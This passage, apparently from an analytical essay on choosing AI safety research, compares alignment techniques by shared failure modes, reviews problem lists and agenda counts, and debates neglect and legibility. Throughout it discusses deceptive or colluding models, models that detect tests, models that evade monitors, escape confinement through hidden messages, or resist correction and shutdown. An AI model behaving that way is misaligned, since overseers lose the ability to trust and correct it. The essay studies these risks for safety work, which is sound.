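The safety tax isn't a problem for human feedback, because the method also makes models more helpful and less offensive, which companies want for commercial reasons. Capability growth does make it fail, because raters can't reward a true statement if they can't tell that it is true. Replacing the raters with an AI may let feedback keep up with better models, but the AI that gives the feedback might collude with the one that receives it. Dung and Mai also know of no evidence that AI feedback works when the AI giving it is much weaker than the one receiving it, so the method could fail if a new generation of models is much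 more capable than the last.

They think debate has a limit too, since gorillas could not judge a debate between people in any format. They rate debate as safe from early deception because honest debaters win in the theorems about it.

Representation engineering does well on emergent misalignment because other researchers have traced that problem to internal features resembling a bad persona, which developers could look for and suppress. But developers apply it after a model has acquired its abilities, and a model that is deceptive by then might trick them. Training with it might also teach a model to deceive more skilfully.

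If Scientist AI really has no goals, it has no reason to deceive anyone. But it would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so developers would be tempted to use something else. Iterated amplification takes a lot of human work because a person has to break down every task. That person also largely determines which skills the AI learns, so Dung and Mai don't expect the method to fail as AI becomes more capable.

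### Cheap methods share their weaknesses

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, the cheapest training methods, have nearly the same weaknesses. They share five of the seven, and AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical ratings. All three methods adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities from text, and they rely on judgements of its work.

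These methods are also easy to combine. Debate and amplification, by contrast, assume that a system acquires its abilities and its alignment together, and Scientist AI needs new training methods. A company that adds whatever fits its existing process will therefore tend to collect safeguards that fail together. Representation engineering is the exception, because it fits that process but has different weaknesses.

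Dangerous generalisation threatens every technique except Scientist AI, which doesn't depend on alignment training. Dangerous generalisation is therefore the best candidate in the table for the common cause c. It is also close to the difficulty that Soares thinks most alignment plans leave out.

Debate and representation engineering complement each other best among the techniques that developers might be able to afford. Of the two, only debate is prone to collusion, capability growth, emergent misalignment and hard evaluation, and only representation engineering is prone to early deception. The only failure mode they share is dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on fitting debate into how companies already train their models.

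They also argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails differently from existing ones to a more reliable technique that fails in the same way. Suppose a developer has one safeguard that fails 10% of the time and can add either of two others. The first fails 5% of the time, but only when the existing safeguard also fails, so both fail 5% of the time. The second fails 30% of the time, independently of the existing safeguard, so both fail 3% of the time, which makes it the better addition even though it is less reliable on its own.

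Techniques with a high safety tax may need a different kind of developer. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could work on Scientist AI and amplification because they aren't under the same pressure to keep up with rivals. They also see value in keeping other methods in reserve, such as another kind of training in case current training produces models that strongly resist shutdown.

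### How reliable are the ratings?

Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". The ratings are their own judgements, informed by other people's research, and nobody has tested whether the techniques fail as predicted. They also don't estimate how likely each condition is. This matters for Scientist AI, which has only one definite weakness in the table but would still be useless if developers are almost certain not to pay for it.

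Their written reasoning contradicts the table in several places. They write that the AIs working on different parts of a task in iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but rate the technique as prone to neither. Later they name debate and Scientist AI as the only techniques that early deception may not threaten, which also contradicts the table. They write that capability growth is a failure mode of Scientist AI, but rate it as unclear. They describe representation engineering as prone to early deception "but not to the others", but rate it as prone to dangerous generalisation.

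If the written reasoning is right, amplification has four weaknesses instead of two, which weakens the case that it is one of the most promising techniques. The findings about methods that need few resources, dangerous generalisation, and debate's fit with representation engineering don't depend on these cells.

Debate's good rating on early deception matters more, and it is doubtful, because a deceptively aligned model could argue honestly throughout training and behave differently later. If debate is also prone to early deception, representation engineering doesn't make up for that weakness, and the two techniques share two ways to fail.

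Each rating also covers only one condition. Collusion defeats debate, and early deception defeats representation engineering. Models that were deceiving people would have an obvious reason to collude, so a developer who combined the two techniques could easily see both fail together.

Dung and Mai left control, governance and safety evaluations out of the table to keep the analysis focused, but they consider all three promising additions because they work so differently from the other techniques. Control, for instance, doesn't require good behaviour to carry over to new situations, so it could still work when dangerous generalisation had made the other techniques fail. But monitors can collude with the model they watch, a sudden jump in that model's capabilities can leave them too weak to oversee it, and a developer in a race may not use them. Governance could require the developer to use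 monitors and could slow the jump in capabilities.

A model that recognises when it is being tested would probably weaken governance, control and scalable oversight at once, since all three depend on how it behaves during tests. Interpretability is the most likely to keep working, provided that its tools don't depend on the model's cooperation. The agendas are therefore less likely to fail together than the cheap training methods, but their failures are not independent.

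### Thirteen problems and the agendas that address them

A developer can also be left unprotected against a problem because hardly anybody works on it. In an annual review of technical AI safety, Arb Research divided public work from December 2024 to November 2025 into about 70 agendas. The reviewers guessed which of 13 problems each agenda would affect if it succeeded. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) gives the counts.

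The problems come from David Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), which also explains how he hoped to solve each with a single approach, now called Safeguarded AI. People would write a formal specification of what the AI must not let happen, and build a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world. A powerful AI, confined to a secure computer, would then search for a plan. It would also have to prove that the plan meets the specification according to the model, and a simple program could check the proof.

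Several of the problems concern a decisive protective act, such as Herd's pivotal act of stopping every rival project.

| Problem | Agendas | Dalrymple's proposed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Goals learned in training lead to unintended behaviour in new situations | 29 | Require a proof that covers every situation in the model, including those nobody tested |
| A superintelligence can fool the people who supervise it | 26 | Have people check specifications instead of judging how good a plan looks |
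| Human values are complicated, and small mistakes in specifying them could be catastrophic | 24 | Specify only the absence of a catastrophe and a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water |
| A superintelligence can hack the software that supervises it | 13 | Prove that the computing environment is secure before training a dangerous model |
| Almost any goal gives an AI reasons to protect itself and acquire resources | 8 | Set short, limited tasks, and give no extra credit for certainty beyond, say, 98% |
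| A confined AI may escape, for instance by hiding messages in its output | 8 | Limit how complicated its plans can be, and strictly control physical access |
| An AI that pursues a goal has reasons to resist correction | 6 | Build in a shutdown timer instead of an off switch |
| A decisive protective act may be unfair or concentrate power | 4 | Let everyone affected contribute specifications, and search for a fair bargain |
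| People may be unable to bargain with superintelligences as equals | 3 | Keep the AI confined, so that people don't have to bargain with it |
| An AI with a humanlike mind is not necessarily safe (his example is Stalin) | 3 | Don't use humanlike minds for the most important tasks |
| Someone else deploys an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 | Limit computing power worldwide, and monitor it |
| A decisive protective act requires dangerous capabilities | 1 | Accept this, and negotiate internationally over how to use them |
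| A decisive protective act requires plans that nobody can understand | 0 | Have people check the model and the specification, and a program check the plan |

One problem at the bottom of the table is that an AI that can stop every careless developer in the world can also do enormous harm, so people would have to trust it before they could use it for protection. Another is that if its plan had a million steps that no expert could follow, people would have to approve the plan without knowing what it would do.

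An agenda can count towards several problems, and there are 128 matches between agendas and problems. The three problems with the most agendas account for 62% of these matches, and the six with the fewest account for 11%.

The most popular problem is nearly the same as the condition that threatens six of the seven techniques in Dung and Mai's table, so researchers are already working on the most likely common cause of failure. But we can't tell from the count how close they are to solving it. Suppose each of 29 agendas had a 5% chance of solving a problem, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95^29, or about 77%. Three agendas with a 40% chance each would do slightly better, at 78%. If the 29 all relied on one assumption that had a 50% chance of being false, the chance that at least one succeeded would drop to about 39%.

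### Why a count can be low

The counts depend on quick judgements. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, and its reviewers say they aren't specialists in most of the work. They call the matches between agendas and problems their "best guess". For instance, they matched weak-to-strong generalisation with the problem of models hacking software supervisors but not with the problem of models fooling human supervisors, although the agenda aims to get good behaviour from models whose supervisors make mistakes.

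The zero at the bottom of the table is open to the same doubt. The reviewers matched Guaranteed-Safe AI, an agenda that includes Dalrymple's own work, with five problems. They did not match it with plans that nobody can understand, although his approach has an answer to that problem. A different reviewer might well have counted at least one agenda there.

A commenter on Dalrymple's list doubted that any program could check a plan against a model of the real world, because the model would have too many possible states. Dalrymple replied that a program can get sound guarantees from a simplified model, though they may be too weak to justify using the plan. He didn't expect existing methods to scale well, and thought the hard part was building a good enough framework for modelling the world.

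Some problems have low counts because the review leaves out most of the relevant work. It covers technical research but not policy, misuse, resilience or the rights of AI systems. For example, Dalrymple's answer to the risk of someone else deploying first is a worldwide limit on computing power, which is a matter of governance. Two of the agendas that Arb Research matched with this problem address it indirectly. One tries to make the safeguards in openly available models harder to remove. The other looks for overlooked methods that improve both safety and performance, which careless developers might adopt out of self-interest. The count of three is therefore good evidence that few technical agendas address the careless rival, but it doesn't measure how many people work on treaties.

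Researchers may also reject a problem's premise. *Orthodox Problems* describes the list as one view of the field. Somebody who expects many small improvements to make AI safe has no reason to study decisive protective acts, and may think planning one is dangerous. If most researchers reject the premise, a count of one or zero reflects disagreement more than neglect.

It may also be hard to start work on these problems. The reviewers admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that can already fill a paper. An experiment on misgeneralising goals needs a model, some training data and a test, but it is much less clear what experiment would show that a decisive protective act was fair.

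Fairness remains a difficult problem even though Dalrymple has proposed a precise answer. He suggests that everyone affected should bargain, and that if they fail to agree, one person chosen at random should decide. A commenter objected that this gives fanatics too much power. Suppose a few people want the AI to hurt everyone they consider a heretic. Everyone else would concede a great deal to avoid even a small chance that one of those few was chosen, so a tiny group could dominate the outcome. Four agendas address fairness in some way, but that doesn't mean any of them can meet this objection.

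Finally, the list of 13 problems is incomplete. Most of them concern hidden aims, wrong targets or a careless rival. In the comments, Dalrymple treats deliberate misuse as part of the problem of someone else deploying first, so the same three agendas address both the careless rival and the general planning a coup. For an honest model that designs a faulty safety test, the closest problem on the list is plans nobody can understand, though some of the 26 agendas on models fooling their supervisors would probably help to catch the mistake. Gradual displacement isn't on the list. Four of Arb's agendas might still be relevant to it because they deal with how AI could concentrate power, but even a perfect count of agendas for the listed problems would not show how many people are trying to prevent gradual displacement.

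## How far should this exercise guide the choice of research?

A researcher whose agenda would leave most of the six test failures unsolved can't decide whether to switch to another one from residual risk alone. Residual risk is what remains after an agenda has fully succeeded, and one more researcher usually makes that success only slightly more likely.

### What one more researcher is worth

A simple formula includes both considerations:

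value of extra effort = increase in the chance of success × reduction in risk if the agenda succeeds.

Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 20%, and that success would cut it to 10% for agenda A but only to 18% for agenda B. One more researcher raises A's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points and B's by 0.1 points. Joining A then lowers the risk by 0.0001 × 10 = 0.001 percentage points, while joining B lowers it by 0.001 × 2 = 0.002 points. The researcher would therefore reduce the risk twice as much by joining B, even though B's success would leave most of the risk in place.

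The number of people already working on an agenda matters because it affects how much a newcomer adds. If the chance of success grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, the hundredth researcher adds about a tenth as much as the tenth did.

The calculation changes if the agendas reduce risk only in combination. Suppose that the risk falls from 20% to 10% only if A and B both succeed, and that their chances of success are independent. Effort on A then reduces the expected risk by the increase in A's chance of success, times B's chance, times 10 percentage points.

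| A's chance of success | B's chance of success | Risk removed by joining A | Risk removed by joining B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 0.0004 points | **0.004 points** |
| 4% | 80% | **0.0008 points** | 0.0004 points |
| 4% | 0% | 0 | **0.0004 points** |

When A and B are equally likely to succeed, work on B is worth ten times as much as work on A, because a newcomer makes more difference there. When B is already likely to succeed and A is far behind, work on A is worth twice as much as work on B. If B has no chance, work on A achieves nothing.

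Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of aligned agents, made a similar point in a comment on Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020). She distinguished aligning one system with one user from aligning all AI systems with society, and argued that which deserves more effort depends on how fast each would advance anyway, how hard each is, and how much one depends on the other. On her view, researchers should work on the societal problem if somebody will align single systems in time regardless, but should start with single systems if aligning them would make the societal problem easy.

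### When success is only partial

Full success may also be impossible, or nobody may be able to define it. Value learning has this problem because behaviour alone doesn't determine what a person values.

Partial success is more likely than full success. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes models becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. If that continues, developers will deploy systems that are better aligned than today's but still not safe enough.

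Suppose an agenda has a 2% chance of full success, which would cut the risk by 10 points, and a 40% chance of a half-success, which would cut it by 3. The chance of full success is worth 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points, and the chance of a half-success is worth 0.40 × 3 = 1.2 points. Someone who considered only full success would miss six sevenths of the agenda's value. They would also rate it no higher than an agenda that has the same chance of full success but is useless if it only half-succeeds.

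The value of partial success varies greatly between methods. Debate can use partial interpretability, for example, but Wentworth's plan to retarget a model's search can't. For control, the value depends on what the model is trying to do. Suppose a monitor catches each act of sabotage half the time, independently. A plan that takes ten acts would escape notice about once in a thousand attempts, but a model that needs to copy itself only once would succeed half the time. Partial success can even do harm, as in Krueger's "ditch of danger".

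Even so, assuming full success is useful because it shows the most an agenda could achieve. If full success would leave a problem untouched, partial success will rarely do better. For instance, a thousand more researchers on the four technical agendas would not stop the careless rival unless they made the methods so cheap that the rival adopted them.

*Wei Dai's Shortform* lists other dangers that might remain even if nobody lost control of AI. Treating AI systems well may require an understanding of consciousness. The economics of advanced AI may favour concentrated power in a way that nobody can fix. Protecting people from AI persuasion may require a theory of how philosophy makes progress, which could take decades to develop. Dai thinks at least one of these problems probably can't be reduced to an acceptable level without a very long pause.

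If he is right, finding a problem that no agenda touches is not by itself a reason to work on it. Solving the problem may greatly reduce risk even though working on it barely raises the chance of solving it.

### A test from 2020

Critch's essay allows a limited test of how well anyone can make such judgements. He scored ten existing research areas on how much further contributions would help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. He also scored how neglected each area was in 2015 and 2020, and forecast its neglect in 2030. He called the scores "entirely subjective". All are out of 10, and a high neglect score means that too few people work on the area.

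| Research area | Usefulness | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Forecast, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness in unfamiliar situations | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations (theories of what agents are and how they decide) | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Training many agents together | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
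| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch gave preference learning a score of 1 because he expected companies to use it mainly to model consumers and sell products and advertisements. He also thought progress in alignment as a whole would speed up the deployment of powerful systems, leaving less time to negotiate treaties about them.

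Interpretability scored 8 partly because it could help institutions that rely heavily on AI understand one another and cooperate. It could also make regulation easier to pass, because a company can't plausibly call a legal requirement impossible once researchers have published the technique needed to meet it.

Christiano disagreed about both robustness and alignment. Critch had assumed that companies release a system once it reaches a fixed level of reliability, so research only brings the release forward. Christiano thought they weigh reliability against other qualities. Suppose a company releases a system when its scores for reliability and speed add up to 100. If research raises reliability from 60 to 70, the company can release the system at a speed of 30 instead of 40, and the released system is more reliable. Critch replied that reliability matters so much more than anything else that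 he could treat it as the only factor.

Christiano argued that AI systems might competently pursue things nobody wants, and that alignment reduces this danger directly by giving developers more control over what their systems try to do. Firms and governments could also use aligned AI through the institutions they already have. Critch answered that making everyone more powerful doesn't make society healthier and might hasten a disaster. He wanted systems whose design makes them visibly fair and beneficial to everyone, not just loyal to their users.

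Shah argued that preference learning should be useful even if Critch was right about the risks, because regulators will demand properties that are hard to define in code, such as fairness. Shah gave the example of a rule that language models must almost never deceive people into thinking they are human. Developers can meet such a demand by collecting examples of behaviour that does and doesn't comply, training a system on them, and making sure the result holds up in new situations. The last two steps need preference learning and robustness, the two areas Critch rated lowest. I find this persuasive because it shows that a low score for one area can undermine a high score for another that depends on it.

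### How the forecasts of neglect have fared

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, Arb Research's annual survey, estimates how many full-time researchers work on each agenda. Its categories differ from Critch's, so the table gives the closest matches.

| Critch's area | Forecast neglect, 2030 | Closest agendas in 2025 | Estimated full-time researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 0 | Improving models by adjusting their outputs | Over 500 |
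| Interpretability | 2 | Reverse engineering; sparse coding | 100–200; 50–100 |
| Agent foundations | 7 | Learning-theoretic agenda; natural abstractions | 3; 1–10 |
| Computational social choice | 4 | Aligning AI with many groups' values; with a social contract | 5–15; 5–10 |
| Training many agents together | 0 | Theory for aligning multiple AIs; tools for doing so | 10; 10–15 |

Critch's forecasts for preference learning and interpretability seem accurate so far. He expected commercial demand to fill both areas, and they are now among the best staffed. Agent foundations remains small, as he predicted, though Arb Research gives no total for it.

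Critch's forecast for training many agents together covered the whole field, including companies that want fleets of cooperating machines, while the survey covers only safety research. The small number of safety researchers working on the subject therefore doesn't show that his forecast was wrong. His forecast for social choice is hard to judge for the same reason, since many economists and computer scientists who study group decisions would not appear in the survey.

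The staffing figures are as rough as the survey's problem counts. The reviewers used only public information and counted some people under several agendas. A commenter from AE Studio, one of the organisations covered, reported that three of its works were listed with correct links but invented titles. Critch's forecasts run for another four years.

Even with perfect figures, we could test only Critch's forecasts of neglect. More than 500 people working on an agenda is good evidence that others will do the work, but not that the work reduces risk. Critch also scored only areas that already had researchers. Control had an estimated 5 to 50 researchers by 2025, but it isn't on his list, so someone choosing from the list in 2020 could not have chosen to help start it.

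### Could solving a problem make things worse?

Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, argues that success can increase the risk, which the formula so far does not allow for. Company leaders and policymakers understand a visible ("legible") problem well enough that they probably won't deploy an AI, or allow others to, until it is solved. A hidden ("illegible") problem is obscure or hard to grasp, so they may deploy anyway. Solving a visible problem removes a reason to wait and leaves less time for the hidden ones. Work on visible problems may therefore have little value or even do harm, and making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it.

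This can happen if leaders will deploy a powerful AI as soon as researchers solve a visible problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that other researchers have a 5% chance each year of solving a hidden problem, and that deploying without that solution carries a 30% risk of catastrophe. If the visible problem takes ten years to solve, there is a 60% chance that the hidden one is still open, so the risk of catastrophe is 18%. Extra effort that solves the visible problem in five years raises that chance to 77% and the risk to 23%.

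Now suppose leaders will deploy after five years whatever happens, and that leaving the visible problem unsolved carries a separate 20% risk. Solving it in time cuts the total risk from 39% to 23%. The argument therefore depends on whether leaders wait.

Several commenters doubted that safety problems hold up deployment. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Grok's developer, xAI, about a week after the chatbot's "MechaHitler" incident. Another expected competition to push companies into deploying a system even if everyone could see a 20% chance of a catastrophic safety problem. Dai replied that his conclusion would still apply to whichever problems do hold up deployment. His argument survives on those terms, but it may apply to few problems.

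Companies' policies give mixed evidence about whether they would hold back a model. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's revised safety rules, criticizes them for having no required approval step before a model is released. An article in Lawfare quotes a leading company as expecting to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. Better governance could therefore strengthen Dai's argument. If the law held back every system until it met certain standards, solving the problems covered by those standards would bring deployment closer, and legislators can't write standards for problems they haven't noticed.

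Other replies concern the research itself. One commenter thought the model too simple, because many visible problems don't delay anything. If nobody improved the document that sets out how a company's AI should behave, the company would release an equally capable AI on the same date with a worse document. This commenter also thought researchers often make the most progress once a problem is visible, because they can then study it in experiments. Another commenter worried that common ways of solving visible problems make hidden ones worse, and gave training on human feedback as the main example.

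Dai also restates Christiano's counterargument that people may have to solve a visible problem first to learn how to solve a hidden one. For example, training current models on human feedback could teach researchers things they need to align much more capable ones. Dai would ask whether an even less visible problem would be safer and more valuable to work on.

Much of the disagreement is about who can see which problems, and when. One commenter suggested that many researchers who work with current models expect today's hidden problems to become obvious as AI improves, so they want solutions ready by then. Dai expects some philosophical problems to stay hidden until it is too late. His follow-up list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, includes the danger that AIs' skill at coordinating will concentrate resources and power. He doubts that even the greatest plausible effort could make every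 listed problem visible to the people who matter. He hopes future AI advisers might understand them, but those advisers would need to be good at philosophy, and he considers making AI good at philosophy another largely hidden problem.

Dai's argument also makes it hard to check that a hidden problem is real. He at first declined to give examples because he thought most readers would not understand a real one or would dismiss it. A commenter suspected that people neglect many such problems for good reason. A researcher who wants to act on the argument could start by explaining one problem to someone who decides about deployment. A successful explanation may change a decision, and the objections to a failed one may show whether the problem was obscure or just unimportant.

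### Running the exercise on one project

Suppose a researcher plans to build a detector that reads a model's activations and reports when the model believes it is being tested. She could assess the project in seven steps.

1. **Define success so that someone could check it.** For instance, the detector catches 95% of cases in which a model treats its situation as a test, and rarely raises a false alarm.
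2. **Assume success and go through the six test failures.** Developers could discount the server model's good behaviour whenever it knew about the test, so the danger from hidden aims falls. The general, the careless rival and the health service's bad target are unaffected.
3. **Name the people who would have to act.** Developers would have to run the detector, take its warnings seriously, and avoid training the model until the warnings stop.
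4. **Repeat the exercise with a version that half works.** A detector that catches 60% of cases could still show that a set of tests is unreliable. It could do harm if developers treated its silence as proof that a model was unaware of the test.
5. **Estimate what would happen without her.** If a laboratory would build the same detector a year later, she contributes a year of earlier use and not the whole reduction in risk.
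6. **Find out which decisions are waiting for the result.** If a company would release a model as soon as the detector stayed silent, she should list the problems that would still be open on that day.
7. **Compare the project with her next-best option.** She can make a low and a high guess for each factor in the formula and see whether the ranking changes.

If it does change, she knows which guess to check first. She can spend an afternoon asking a few people at the laboratories whether they already plan to build such a detector, which could save her a year's work.
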